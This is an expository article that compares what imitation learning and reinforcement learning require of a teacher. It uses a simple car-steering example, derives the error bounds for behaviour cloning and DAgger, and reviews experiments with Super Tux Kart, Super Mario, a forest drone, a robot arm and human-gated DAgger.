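# What imitation learning and reinforcement learning require: an expert who can label any state, or a reward signal

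## What does each method ask of its teacher?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two families of methods for training a machine to act. In imitation learning, the machine copies an expert, who may be a person or another program. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries actions, receives a number called a reward that measures how well it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards. Engineers use both for robots, game-playing programs and language models, and often apply one after the other to the same system. Only one kind of imitation learning needs an expert who can give the right action in any situation. Reinforcement learning needs both a reward signal and an environment where the learner can act.

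### A car on a road for 100 steps

Take a program that must steer a car along a road for ten seconds and picks a steering angle ten times a second. It makes 100 choices. The *state* is the situation the program is in when it must choose: where the car sits in its lane, which way it points, how fast it is going, how the road bends ahead. The *action* is the steering angle. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of actions in one attempt, so here T = 100. The *reward* is a number for how good an action or a whole attempt was. Let the car earn 1 for each step it spends inside its lane and 0 for each step outside, so that a perfect drive earns 100. (Some authors count costs instead. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.)

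Steering is one of the oldest examples in the field. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project from the 1980s. Its neural network, which had five hidden units, turned a 30-by-32 image of the road into a steering command and drove a vehicle across North America. According to Barnes's lecture slides, *Introduction to Imitation Learning*, ALVINN was trained on about five minutes of driving per type of road.

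Unlike most machine learning programs, a steering program influences its own inputs. If it turns left at step 60, the camera shows a different piece of road at step 61, whereas a program that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduces a notation for this that most later work has kept. When policy π drives from the start, the probability that the car is in a given state at step t depends on everything π did before t. Averaging those probabilities over all T steps gives d_π, the *distribution of states the policy visits*.

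Suppose an expert driver stays in the lane for all 100 steps. The expert's distribution puts its whole weight on in-lane states. Now suppose a learner steers exactly as the expert does until step 60, makes one wrong turn there, lands on the hard shoulder at step 61 and stays on it to the end, because it never learned what to do on a shoulder. Its distribution puts 0.6 on the lane and 0.4 on the shoulder. The road, the car and the starting point were the same, and yet two fifths of the states the learner met appear nowhere in the expert's driving. The total reward follows from the same distribution:

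J(π) = T × (average reward per step under d_π) = 100 × 0.6 = 60.

This can happen even when the car stays in its lane. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car whose input includes its own previous action. In recordings of human drivers, one moment of braking nearly always follows another, so the program learns to brake whenever it has just braked. If it brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of the next state, and the car keeps braking.

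### Four kinds of answer

A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert doing the task. As the driver drives, the machine stores the state and the steering angle at every step, so one drive yields 100 pairs. The simplest way to use them is *behaviour cloning*, ordinary supervised learning in which the program looks for the policy that gives the recorded angles the highest probability. The driver's own driving determines which states are in the recording. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses "demonstration" only for data with both states and actions, and "observation" for data with states alone. A dashcam film with no record of the wheel would be an observation, and a learner would have to infer the steering.

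An *expert label* is the action an expert names as the right one when given a state the learner has reached. The program drives, and the expert then labels a state from that drive. If the car is on the shoulder and pointing at a hedge at step 61, the label might be "eight degrees to the right". A label has the same form as one line of a demonstration, but the state comes from the learner's driving, and the expert may never have been in it. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the standard method of this kind, collects such labels over repeated drives and retrains on all of them. Ross and colleagues tried it on a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human player as the expert.

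A *score* is only a number. The drive above gets 60. If the score arrives step by step, the learner can see that the zeros begin at step 61, but the faulty action came at step 60, and the zeros don't show which angle would have kept the car in its lane. If a single score arrives at the end, the learner cannot even tell when things went wrong. A survey of robot teaching, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), distinguishes corrective feedback, which shows the learner how to improve, from evaluative feedback, which shows it how well it performs. Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, explains that a learner that gets only evaluations must therefore try alternatives and compare the results, which researchers call *exploration*.

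A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a learner's behaviour. For the car, that is 10 to 20 steps. If the car holds its lane in one clip and wanders over the line in the other, the person picks the first. The person may also call the two equal or decline to compare them. The answer includes no steering angle or score, and it doesn't indicate whether the better clip was any good. A second network, the *reward model*, turns many of these answers into a reward that the learner can train on. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. They also used it to teach a car to drive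 with the flow of traffic.

### The requirements side by side

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from recorded demonstrations, as cloning does, but infers a reward under which the driver's behaviour would be the best or nearly the best possible, and then trains a policy on that reward. Many rewards fit any given driver, so the method needs an extra condition to choose among them. Barnes points out that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, since it makes every way of driving equally good.

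| Method | Must the teacher be able to do the task? | Must the teacher answer about states it did not choose? | Must the learner act in the environment? | Must the learner explore? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | No | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes, at least well enough to name the right action | Yes, with an action | Yes | No |
| Imitation through an inferred reward | Yes | No | Usually; some versions work from fixed data | Usually |
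| Reinforcement learning from a given reward | No | Yes, with a number (a program usually does this) | Yes, unless logs of earlier attempts exist | Yes, with the same exception |
| Reinforcement learning from comparisons | No, but it must recognise the better attempt | Yes, with a preference | Yes | Yes |

DAgger has a "No" under exploration because the expert names the right action, so the learner does not have to discover it by trial. The learner does end up on road shoulders and in hedges, but it gets there by mistake.

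A reward has to cover any state the learner reaches, just as an expert does, although the popular summary treats this burden as peculiar to imitation. If the learner steers a car into the oncoming lane, something must still produce a number for that state. The burden is lighter for a reward because it requires only a score, not the correct action. A few lines of code that test whether the car is between two painted lines work as well on the shoulder as in the lane, whereas a good driver may not know what steering angle gets a car out of a ditch. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), recommends reward-based training when outcomes are easier to judge than actions are to label.

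How often that holds depends on the task. Gao and colleagues note that a program can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but that judging cleanliness needs other evidence. Driving is a doubtful case. Osa and colleagues list it among the tasks that are easy for an expert to demonstrate but hard to write a reward for, unlike Go or the Atari video games, where the score is unambiguous. The lane reward used here supports their view, because a car could earn all 100 points while running over a pedestrian.

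### An expert on call, and somewhere to drive

Contrary to the popular summary, only one of the four families of imitation learning in Barnes's table, interactive imitation, needs an expert on call. The University of Washington's *Imitation Learning* lecture makes the same distinction in its map of the field. The map divides problems by whether an expert is available at all and, later, by whether that expert is still available once the learner runs its own policy, which separates DAgger from cloning. Spencer and colleagues study a learner that has recorded demonstrations and a simulator but no expert to query. They argue that this is enough for many problems, provided the demonstrator had at least some chance of visiting every state the learner will reach.

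Reinforcement learning also requires more than a reward, because the car has to drive to find out that its policy earns 60. Gao and colleagues list what this involves on real machines: time, wear and resets. After each failure, a person or extra machinery has to put the car back at the start. A simulator avoids most of this, but somebody has to build it, and a policy that works on the simulated road may still fail on the real one.

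*Offline* reinforcement learning trains on logs of earlier attempts, with no new driving. Someone had to make those attempts, and the logs limit what the learner can find out. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that must insert a cup. If the logs hold no successful insertion, more records of failure may not reveal how to do it. Similarly, a thousand logged drives that all end on the shoulder may hold very little information about getting back into the lane. Cloning also needs no environment while it trains, although the driver needed a car and a road to make the recording.

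### What to count

Whether one kind of teaching requires less than another depends on whether we count the number of answers the teacher gives, the time and skill each answer takes, or the number of trials in the environment.

Even the number of answers is less simple than it looks, because a recorded drive can count as one answer or as 100. The choice changes the theory. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, start from an earlier result that no interactive method beats behaviour cloning in general when the bill counts whole drives. They then count single states, and prove that labels on request can win if the expert can recover cheaply from the learner's mistakes. In their accounts each recorded state-action pair costs 1 and each label on request costs C, where C is at least 1 and depends on the application. With N_rec recorded drives and N_ask labels on request,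 the total is

T × N_rec + C × N_ask.

Ten recorded drives of the car cost 1,000. If C is 4, the same budget buys 250 labels on request.

C depends mostly on time and skill. A competent driver records 100 answers in ten seconds, at a tenth of a second each. Suppose, as a guess for illustration, that the same driver needs three seconds to study a single frame from the learner's drive and name an angle. On time alone, C is then 30, and the budget of 1,000 covers 33 labels. Li and Zhang observe that having the expert take over the controls for a short burst of correction may take less effort than labelling the same states one by one.

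Comparisons take about as long per answer but require less skill. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and needed three to five seconds per pair of clips. A training run for the simulated robots used 700 answers, or between 35 minutes and an hour of work by people who could not have done the task themselves. A programmed reward takes almost no effort per answer, but a programmer has to spend time writing it at the start and revising it whenever it turns out to be wrong.

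The teacher's hours don't include the trials a learner must run. Cloning needs none, while DAgger needs at least one new drive for each round of labels. Christiano and colleagues describe reinforcement learning systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is why they ruled out having a person score everything the learner did. Their own learners got human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. The rest took none of the contractors' time, but the learners still had to carry them out. Trials in a simulator take computing time, while trials on a road would require a real car, a safety driver and many repairs.

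## Why does imitation call for an expert who can label any state?

Good drivers rarely make mistakes, so recordings of good driving contain almost no examples of how to recover from one. Dean Pomerleau, who built the ALVINN road-following network, wrote in *ALVINN* (1988) that a network learning from a human driver needs examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

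The first ALVINN avoided the problem because it learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, viewed from many positions and angles, instead of from a person. Pomerleau labelled each scene with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. Two years later the network was learning from a human driver, who kept to the middle of the road. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes how software made up for this by shifting and rotating each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model then adjusted the driver's steering for each new image so that the van would head back to the point the driver had been aiming for.

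In effect, Pomerleau had written a small expert that could label states the driver never visited. It worked only if the camera's position above the ground was known and the mistakes were small enough for geometry to give the right answer, so it couldn't label a state where the van had two wheels in a ditch. Pomerleau also had to decide in advance which mistakes to prepare for, and another network on another road might make different ones.

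### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

Costs are more convenient than rewards here. Let each step in the lane cost 0 and each step off the road cost 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a drive. Let ε be the learner's error rate, the probability that it picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. An engineer can estimate ε by testing the learner on demonstrations held back from training.

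Suppose that T = 100 and that the learner errs with probability 0.001 in any in-lane state. Suppose also that one error leaves the car off the road for good, and that the step with the error and every later step cost 1. The first error comes at step t with probability 0.001 × 0.999^(t−1), and it costs 101 − t. The expected cost is

Σ 0.001 × 0.999^(t−1) × (101 − t) ≈ 4.9, summed over t = 1 to 100.

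Suppose a second learner errs just as often but returns the car to its lane after each error, adding only 2 to the cost each time. Its expected cost is 100 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.2. The two learners would look identical on held-back demonstrations. Doubling the length of the road doubles the second learner's expected cost to 0.4, but raises the first learner's almost fourfold, to 18.8. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use the same sum over the time of the first error to explain why mistakes compound.

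Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the general form of this result, a bound for behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the horizon. It takes only a few lines to derive. Let e_t be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert at step t of a drive by the expert. These probabilities average ε, so they add up to Tε. Until its first error the learner does what the expert would do and meets the states the expert would meet, so the chance that its first error falls at step t is at most e_t. After that, the demonstrations put no limit on its behaviour. At worst it pays 1 for each of the T − t + 1 steps from the error onwards, which is never more than T. Therefore

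J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + Σ e_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ J(expert) + T × Tε = J(expert) + T²ε.

For the car the bound is 10, about twice the true figure, because the last inequality counts every error as if it came at the first step. Some learners do reach the bound. If the car errs with probability 0.1 at step 1 and never again, its average error rate is still 0.001, and its expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The Cornell lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* (2025) give a similar example with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and stays there. The learner sometimes goes to the third, which no demonstration contains, and collects no reward from then on.

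The same thing can happen to a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time and uses its own last prediction as input. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of errors. If the program's error rate is 0.001 when the previous item is correct, the formula gives 4.7 expected errors in 100 items, compared with 0.1 if errors did not spread.

These examples show how badly a cloned policy with a given ε can do, but they don't show that cloning must do badly with a given number of demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's own example, a cloned policy matches the expert after a single demonstration. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found conditions under which the cloned policy's shortfall doesn't grow quadratically with the length of the task.

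In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) considers the explanations a practitioner would probably suspect first when a cloned car in a video game leaves the road. A linear predictor was adequate for predicting the driver's steering, so the model was not too simple. Its error on held-back frames was close to its error on the training frames, so overfitting was unlikely, and more data did not help. The training and held-back frames all came from a person's driving, so they could not show how the program would steer once it had drifted towards the edge.

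Bagnell also advises against reading T too literally. The damage depends on how long the effects of one mistake last, which may be much shorter than the whole task. If a passenger put the car back in its lane ten steps after every error, the relevant horizon would be about ten steps, however long the road.

### DAgger, step by step

One remedy is to train a separate policy for every step. The first learns from ordinary demonstrations. The engineer then lets it act for one step and hands control to the expert, whose next action becomes training data for the second policy. The remaining policies are trained the same way. Each policy trains on the kinds of states it will meet, so later policies can learn to correct earlier policies' mistakes. But the car would need 100 policies for ten seconds of driving, trained one after another, and the method produces nothing usable until the last one is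 finished.

DAgger trains a single policy instead:

1. The expert drives. The program records the states and actions and trains a first policy on them.
2. The current policy drives, and the program stores every state it reaches.
3. The expert names the right action for each of those states. The car does not carry out these actions. If the policy is steering into a hedge and the expert's label is "eight degrees to the right", the car still goes into the hedge, and the states along the way get labels too.
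4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, the engineer keeps whichever policy does best in a validation test.

Keeping the old data prevents the policy from losing the ability to handle situations it no longer gets wrong. Similarly, if one of ALVINN's training drives ended on a long straight stretch, the network would lose the ability to handle curves and learn to always steer straight ahead. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 examples and replaced 15 at a time, removing those whose steering direction was closest to that of a new example.

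Ross and colleagues also allow the expert to share the driving in step 2. In round i, the expert controls each step with probability β_i and the learner controls it otherwise:

π_i = β_i × expert + (1 − β_i) × learner.

The expert still labels every state, whoever was in control. Early policies make many mistakes and can spend whole drives in places that a better policy would never reach, so letting the expert drive some of the time keeps the data relevant. A typical schedule is β_i = p^(i−1). With p = 0.5, the expert drives all of the first round, half of the second and a quarter of the third. The theory requires only that the average of the β_i falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. The simplest choice is to let the expert drive the first round and the learner all the others, and Ross and colleagues report that this often works best. Mixing has a drawback when the expert is a person.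 *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that constant switching between expert and learner makes the machine oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to give good corrections.

### What a mistake costs if the expert takes over

The improved guarantee depends on the *recovery cost*, u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. More exactly, let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish the task. Then u is a number such that, for every action a in every state s the learner may reach,

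Q(s, a) − Q(s, expert's action) ≤ u.

*DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) compares walking across a flat field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. The walker may misstep equally often on both. A wrong step in the field does almost no harm, so u is small, but on the ridge it can end the walk. In the car example, u is 2 if a competent driver can get back from the shoulder in one step.

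The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let H_k be a drive in which the learner steers for the first k steps and the expert steers for the rest. H_0 is then a drive by the expert alone, and H_T is a drive by the learner alone. The difference between their costs is a sum of T small changes:

J(learner) − J(expert) = [J(H_1) − J(H_0)] + [J(H_2) − J(H_1)] + … + [J(H_T) − J(H_(T−1))].

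Take H_59 and H_60. The learner steers the first 59 steps of both, so both have the same probabilities of being in any given state at step 60. There the expert acts in H_59 and the learner acts in H_60. From step 61 the expert drives in both. If learner and expert choose the same action at step 60, the two drives have the same expected cost. If they differ, the learner's choice adds at most u. Each bracket is therefore at most u times the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at that step of its own drive. Adding up all T brackets gives

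J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

Here ε is the learner's average error rate on the states the learner itself visits. In the cloning bound, ε was its error rate on the expert's states, and the two rates can differ greatly. The car that stays on the shoulder errs on 0.1% of the expert's states, but if it picks a wrong angle at every step on the shoulder, it errs on 4.9% of the states it visits. With u = 2, its bound is about 9.8, hardly better than the 10 for cloning. The bound falls to 0.2 only when training has reduced the error rate on the learner's own states to 0.1%.

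So the proof requires labels on the learner's states at the point where the learner's choice at step k is compared with the expert's. The learner's first k − 1 steps of driving led to the state at step k. Measuring the disagreement there, or training the learner to remove it, requires knowing what the expert would do in that state.

If the swap runs in the opposite order, the expert steers the first part of the drive and the learner steers the rest. Neighbouring drives then separate at a state the expert reached, so recorded demonstrations are enough to measure the disagreement. But after a wrong action the learner has to continue without the expert, and in the worst case it is penalized at every remaining step. T therefore replaces u, and the bound from demonstrations alone is T²ε again. An expert who can label the states the learner reaches makes it possible to replace one factor of T with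 u.

### Why repeated rounds settle down

The proof assumes a policy that makes few errors on the states it visits, and it is not obvious that DAgger ever produces one. Training on the mistakes from round 5 changes the policy, so in round 6 it may reach new states and make new mistakes there, and this could continue indefinitely.

Ross and colleagues rule this out, under certain conditions, with a result from online learning, the study of prediction when the data may keep changing. In each round of a repeated game, a player commits to a policy, then sees a batch of labelled states and receives a loss based on the policy's errors on them. The player's average *regret* is its average loss minus that of the best single policy it could have chosen had it known all the batches in advance. With a no-regret method, average regret shrinks towards zero, even when an opponent chooses the batches.

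Retraining on everything collected so far is such a method, provided the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped). Duisterhof and colleagues give the intuition that each new batch changes the policy less than the one before, because it makes up a smaller share of the data. After 50 equal rounds a new batch is about a fiftieth of the data, and after 500 rounds about a five-hundredth. Eventually the policy changes so little that the states it visits next resemble those already collected.

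DAgger turns training into this game by letting the current policy generate the batch. What the player pays in each round is then the policy's error on its own states, exactly the quantity in the proof. If some single policy could fit all the labels with an average error of ε_N, the average payment over N rounds comes close to ε_N too. At least one of the N policies must be as good as the average, and for that policy

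J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant.

DAgger ends with a validation test because the best policy may not be the last one. The result, as Bagnell puts it, is that either the collected labels become too hard for the learner to fit or one of the policies imitates the expert well over the whole task.

The number of rounds in the theorem grows roughly with uT if every round includes unlimited driving, and roughly with u²T² if every round includes only a few drives. For the car, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 200 rounds in the first case and 40,000 in the second, but experimenters have needed far fewer.

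### What "any state" means

The key assumption of interactive imitation, according to the Cornell slides, is the ability to query the expert "at any time and any state during training". The expert needs to label only the states that a partly trained learner reaches, not every possible state. ALVINN's camera image had 960 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be about 10^289 possible images, nearly all of them noise that no road would produce.

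But nobody can write out that shorter list before training begins, because the states a policy visits depend on the labels it was trained on, and those labels depend on the states that earlier policies reached. Ross and colleagues treat the dynamics as unknown and complex, so they cannot calculate which states a policy will visit and have to run it to find out. An expert who can handle gravel but not wet grass may turn out to be sufficient, but not if, for example, the third policy keeps sliding onto the grass.

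Running the learner first restricts the labels to situations in which it needs to be right. Bagnell gives two objections to collecting labels for every plausible road condition at the start instead. The range of possible images is too large to cover, and even with all that data, there may be no policy of the kind being trained that can handle every input. A small network that has to handle every ditch, car park and ploughed field might steer worse on the road.

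All of this assumes that the learner will inevitably make some errors. A learner that copied the expert perfectly would never leave the expert's states, and T²ε would be zero. Even for an imperfect learner, Spencer and colleagues consider an interactive expert necessary only if the learner reaches some states that the expert has no chance of reaching in its own driving.

### The first experiments

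In the Super Tux Kart experiment of 2011, the learner steered a kart at fixed speed around Star Track, a course floating in space where a kart can fall off at any point. Its input was the screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and it used a linear formula to update its steering five times a second. The human player labelled each image with a joystick position. Each method had 20 rounds of one lap, and each lap gave about 1,000 labelled frames.

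More demonstrations did not help the cloned driver, because good laps look much alike and none of them includes a recovery. Bagnell reports that it fell off three or four times a lap however much data it had. A driver trained with SMILe, an earlier interactive method that switches at random among the policies from successive rounds, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger driver almost never fell off after 5 rounds and did not fall off at all after 15.

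Fifteen rounds require about 15,000 labels, or roughly 50 minutes of driving at five frames a second, which is a modest amount for one person. The test was also forgiving, because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall, so no single mistake could ruin more than a short stretch of the lap. It used only one track and one human expert, so the result is little evidence of how well people in general can produce such labels.

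In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of each button press. It labelled 5,000 states per round. The learner's input was only features of the screen and of its own recent actions. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached one, so its demonstrations never showed Mario in that position. Players trained with the iterative methods got stuck in the same places in early rounds, but the planner labelled those states, and the players learned to jump free.

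The stages averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units in length. DAgger's player covered 2,980 units when the planner controlled only the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a little help from the planner freed Mario when he got stuck, which made the data more varied. Learning was much slower when the planner's share fell by only a tenth each round. Even with good labels, the best version covered only about 70% of an average stage.

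A third experiment, on handwriting, suggests when DAgger is worth the extra work. The program read a word letter by letter and used its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. It got 82% of letters right when it read each one by itself. Training with the correct previous letter, the equivalent of cloning, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain was small, and a wrong guess in this task changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same. DAgger also needed no extra labeling here. The right reading of a letter does not depend on what the program guessed before it, so the answer key that came with the data could label any state.

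### When the guarantee is empty

No drive can cost more than T, so a bound on the extra cost is informative only if it is smaller than T. The bound uTε is smaller than T only when u × ε is less than 1. If u = 2, the learner can be wrong on almost half of its own states before the bound becomes uninformative, but if u = 50, an error rate of 2% is enough.

On a mountain ridge, or on a bridge without a barrier, u can be as large as T. Then uTε equals T²ε, and the better guarantee is lost. The expert can still label the state after the fall, but no action leads back up. A very low error rate just before the edge would help, but DAgger does not single out those states, because it counts a wrong angle beside a cliff the same as a wrong angle in a field. Bagnell describes a variant in which the teacher estimates how much loss each action would eventually cause. Training can then concentrate on the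 mistakes that cause the most loss, though this usually requires more computation and more data.

Some statements of the result omit u and say that DAgger's cost grows as Tε. These usually define the cost as the number of times the learner disagrees with the expert. Each disagreement then adds exactly 1 to the cost, so u is 1 by definition, as Spencer and colleagues note. This measure ignores how serious a disagreement is, so a car that matches its expert on 99 steps and drives off a cliff on the hundredth has a cost of only 1.

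Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the difficulty with unrecoverable mistakes does not come from DAgger in particular. They allow the learner to question the expert throughout N attempts at a task with a given number of states. For any learning method, they construct a task in which the expected shortfall is at least proportional to

(number of states) × T² / N.

The learner doesn't visit some of the task's states in its N attempts. When it reaches one of them later, it has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, the rest of the attempt fails. Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate when the expert always acts the same way in the same state, so in the worst case, being able to query the expert brings no improvement. However, in their 2024 work on hybrid imitation, Li and Zhang show that a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole drives needs no more data than cloning, even when the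 learner can't recover from mistakes.

If no available policy fits the labels well, then ε_N, the error of the best one on all the collected states, will stay high no matter how many rounds the learner runs. The no-regret step can fail as well. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, study learners that choose from a fixed set of policies and are penalized for each wrong action. They construct tasks as short as three steps in which the average regret never shrinks to zero, however the learner chooses its one policy per round. They solve this by letting the learner use weighted mixtures of policies. Ross and colleagues had avoided the problem by assuming a smoother training loss, but a policy that does well on the smoother loss may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Bagnell reports that in practice the method works remarkably well even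 where the formal conditions fail.

Sometimes the learner cannot fit the expert's labels because it lacks information needed to choose the right action. Bagnell describes a small drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between the trees of a dense forest nearly as well as a person. Its crashes often happened because it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then flew sideways into it while avoiding another. The controller reacted only to the current view. A pilot who remembers the first tree can correctly label the moment before the crash, but the same view with no tree beside the drone would call for a different label, and the controller cannot tell the two situations apart.

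## Can people label states they did not choose?

The forest drone's pilot struggled to produce the labels that DAgger needs. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) had the pilot fly the first round with a joystick. From the second round on, the learner flew the drone. The pilot kept moving the joystick to show what the drone should do, but the joystick no longer controlled it. DAgger's guarantee assumes that an expert can label states well under these conditions.

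### Steering a drone that does not respond

The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but found it harder to judge how sharply it should turn. Normally a pilot moves the stick, sees the aircraft begin to turn and adjusts. Here the drone didn't respond to the pilot's commands, so the pilot often commanded turns that were too sharp, and a learner that copies such commands can quickly get worse. On the camera picture, Ross and colleagues added a vertical line that slid left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the command would take the drone. They report that the pilot's commands improved.

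The labels also came late. When the drone suddenly swung towards a tree, the pilot needed a moment to react, so the program paired the command with a later image than the one the pilot was reacting to. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone travels 75 centimetres during a half-second delay. To avoid this problem, the pilot labelled a recording of the flight afterwards, played at a third of its real speed.

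DAgger also requires labels for states in which the drone is about to hit a tree. The pilot could take over or force an emergency landing to save the drone, so the data covered only the safer states that the learner would have reached. DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within those states.

After three rounds in a park with about one tree per 12-by-12-metre square, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures. The pilot had flown over 220 metres there without hitting a tree. In a dense forest, with a tree in every 3-by-3-metre square, the drone flew about 40 metres and the pilot about 80. Bagnell's claim that the drone flew nearly as well as a person is therefore generous. The drone did improve over the three rounds, although it got slightly worse in the second round in the forest. Each round also added data, so the improvement does not come from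 the choice of states alone.

### Ten students and a robot arm

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such labels are worth the effort. The first test used a simulated robot and no people. The robot had 30 moves to reach a goal on a 15-by-15 grid and stay there, while avoiding penalty cells that made up 8% of the grid. Each move had a 0.16 probability of taking the robot to a neighbouring cell it hadn't chosen. A program that calculated the best move in every cell served as a perfect expert.

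Over 100 random grids, a weak learner (a linear classifier) did better with DAgger than with demonstrations, though it never matched the expert. An expressive learner, a decision tree of depth 100, matched the expert equally fast with both. When 30% of the labels were random, both methods needed more data but still performed alike. However, the grid suits demonstrations because random slips kept pushing the expert off its route, so its demonstrations included recoveries. Recordings of good human drivers mostly lack these.

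Ten Berkeley students then taught a real robot arm to push one object out of a cluster of four. An attempt succeeded if the centre of at least one object ended up 10 centimetres or more from the centres of the others. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts, in two rounds of 20, with the order of the two jobs varied between students. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with about 40% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled attempts.

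These students had aids much like the drone pilot's. They watched each attempt at half speed, and an overlay showed the size of the movement they were indicating with the mouse. To check the labels, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to give five demonstrations each with the controller and then reproduce their commands in the labelling program. The correlation between the original and reproduced commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending or retracting it. So the students could not reliably label even the states they had chosen themselves.

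The robot's attempts also made the task harder to learn. It got into positions where it had to back up or change direction sharply, and the policies trained on this data made larger errors on held-back examples (3.4 millimetres per movement, against 2.1 for demonstrations). The experiment doesn't separate the effect of poor labels from the effect of harder states. It was a pilot study with ten people and one task, so the 20-point gap is rough.

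A recent result suggests that the problem lies more in the labels than in the states. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), an automated teacher gave exact labels to a robot that retrieves objects from clutter. With 111,555 labels in each case, the robot succeeded 90.7% of the time when most of the labelled states came from its own attempts, and 78.8% when they all came from the teacher's. The two tasks differ, but labelling the robot's own states clearly helped here.

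### A wrong start that more labels do not fix

Laskey and colleagues also constructed a task in which DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with perfect labels and unlimited data. The learner takes three steps down a small tree and can follow only one of two policies, always left or always right. The expert goes left at the top, then keeps going left on the left side of the tree and right on the right side. If a left turn at the top fails a quarter of the time and leads to the right side, three quarters of the demonstrations are left, left, left, and the rest are left, right, right. With enough demonstrations, "left" has a large majority, so behaviour cloning picks "always left", which is the better policy.

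DAgger begins with only a few demonstrations. If it begins with one, there is a 1-in-4 chance that the demonstration is left, right, right. The first policy is then "always right", which leads to the right side of the tree on every attempt. The expert labels every attempt left, right, right, so "right" always remains the majority label. With four initial demonstrations, the chance that all of them are left, right, right is 1 in 256.

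DAgger's guarantee still holds in this example because it compares the learner with the best available policy *on the states collected*, and on the right side of the tree that policy is "always right". A learner that could choose a different action at each fork would not get stuck. But in the grid tests the weak learner was the one that gained from DAgger, so a weak learner isn't always better off with demonstrations.

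### Letting the person take over

People steer well when the machine responds to them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that the random switching in DAgger's mixed rounds feels like a lag in the controls, so the person starts to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives while the person watches. When the car gets into danger, the person takes the wheel, steers the car back to safety and returns control. The program records labels only while the person is driving.

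Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres, so the driver had to weave between lanes. All the policies started from 10,000 labels recorded during ordinary driving. Each method then added five rounds of 2,000 labels, except that HG-DAgger's last round was shorter because the human found too little to correct. In simulation, the HG-DAgger policy learned faster and more steadily than the others, with fewer collisions and road departures. The DAgger policy became unstable in later rounds, as the human's share of control fell from 85% towards 44%. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag spoiled the labels.

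Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. In tests, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, so a difference of one collision and one departure could be luck. The researchers treat these results as a reason for further tests rather than as proof.

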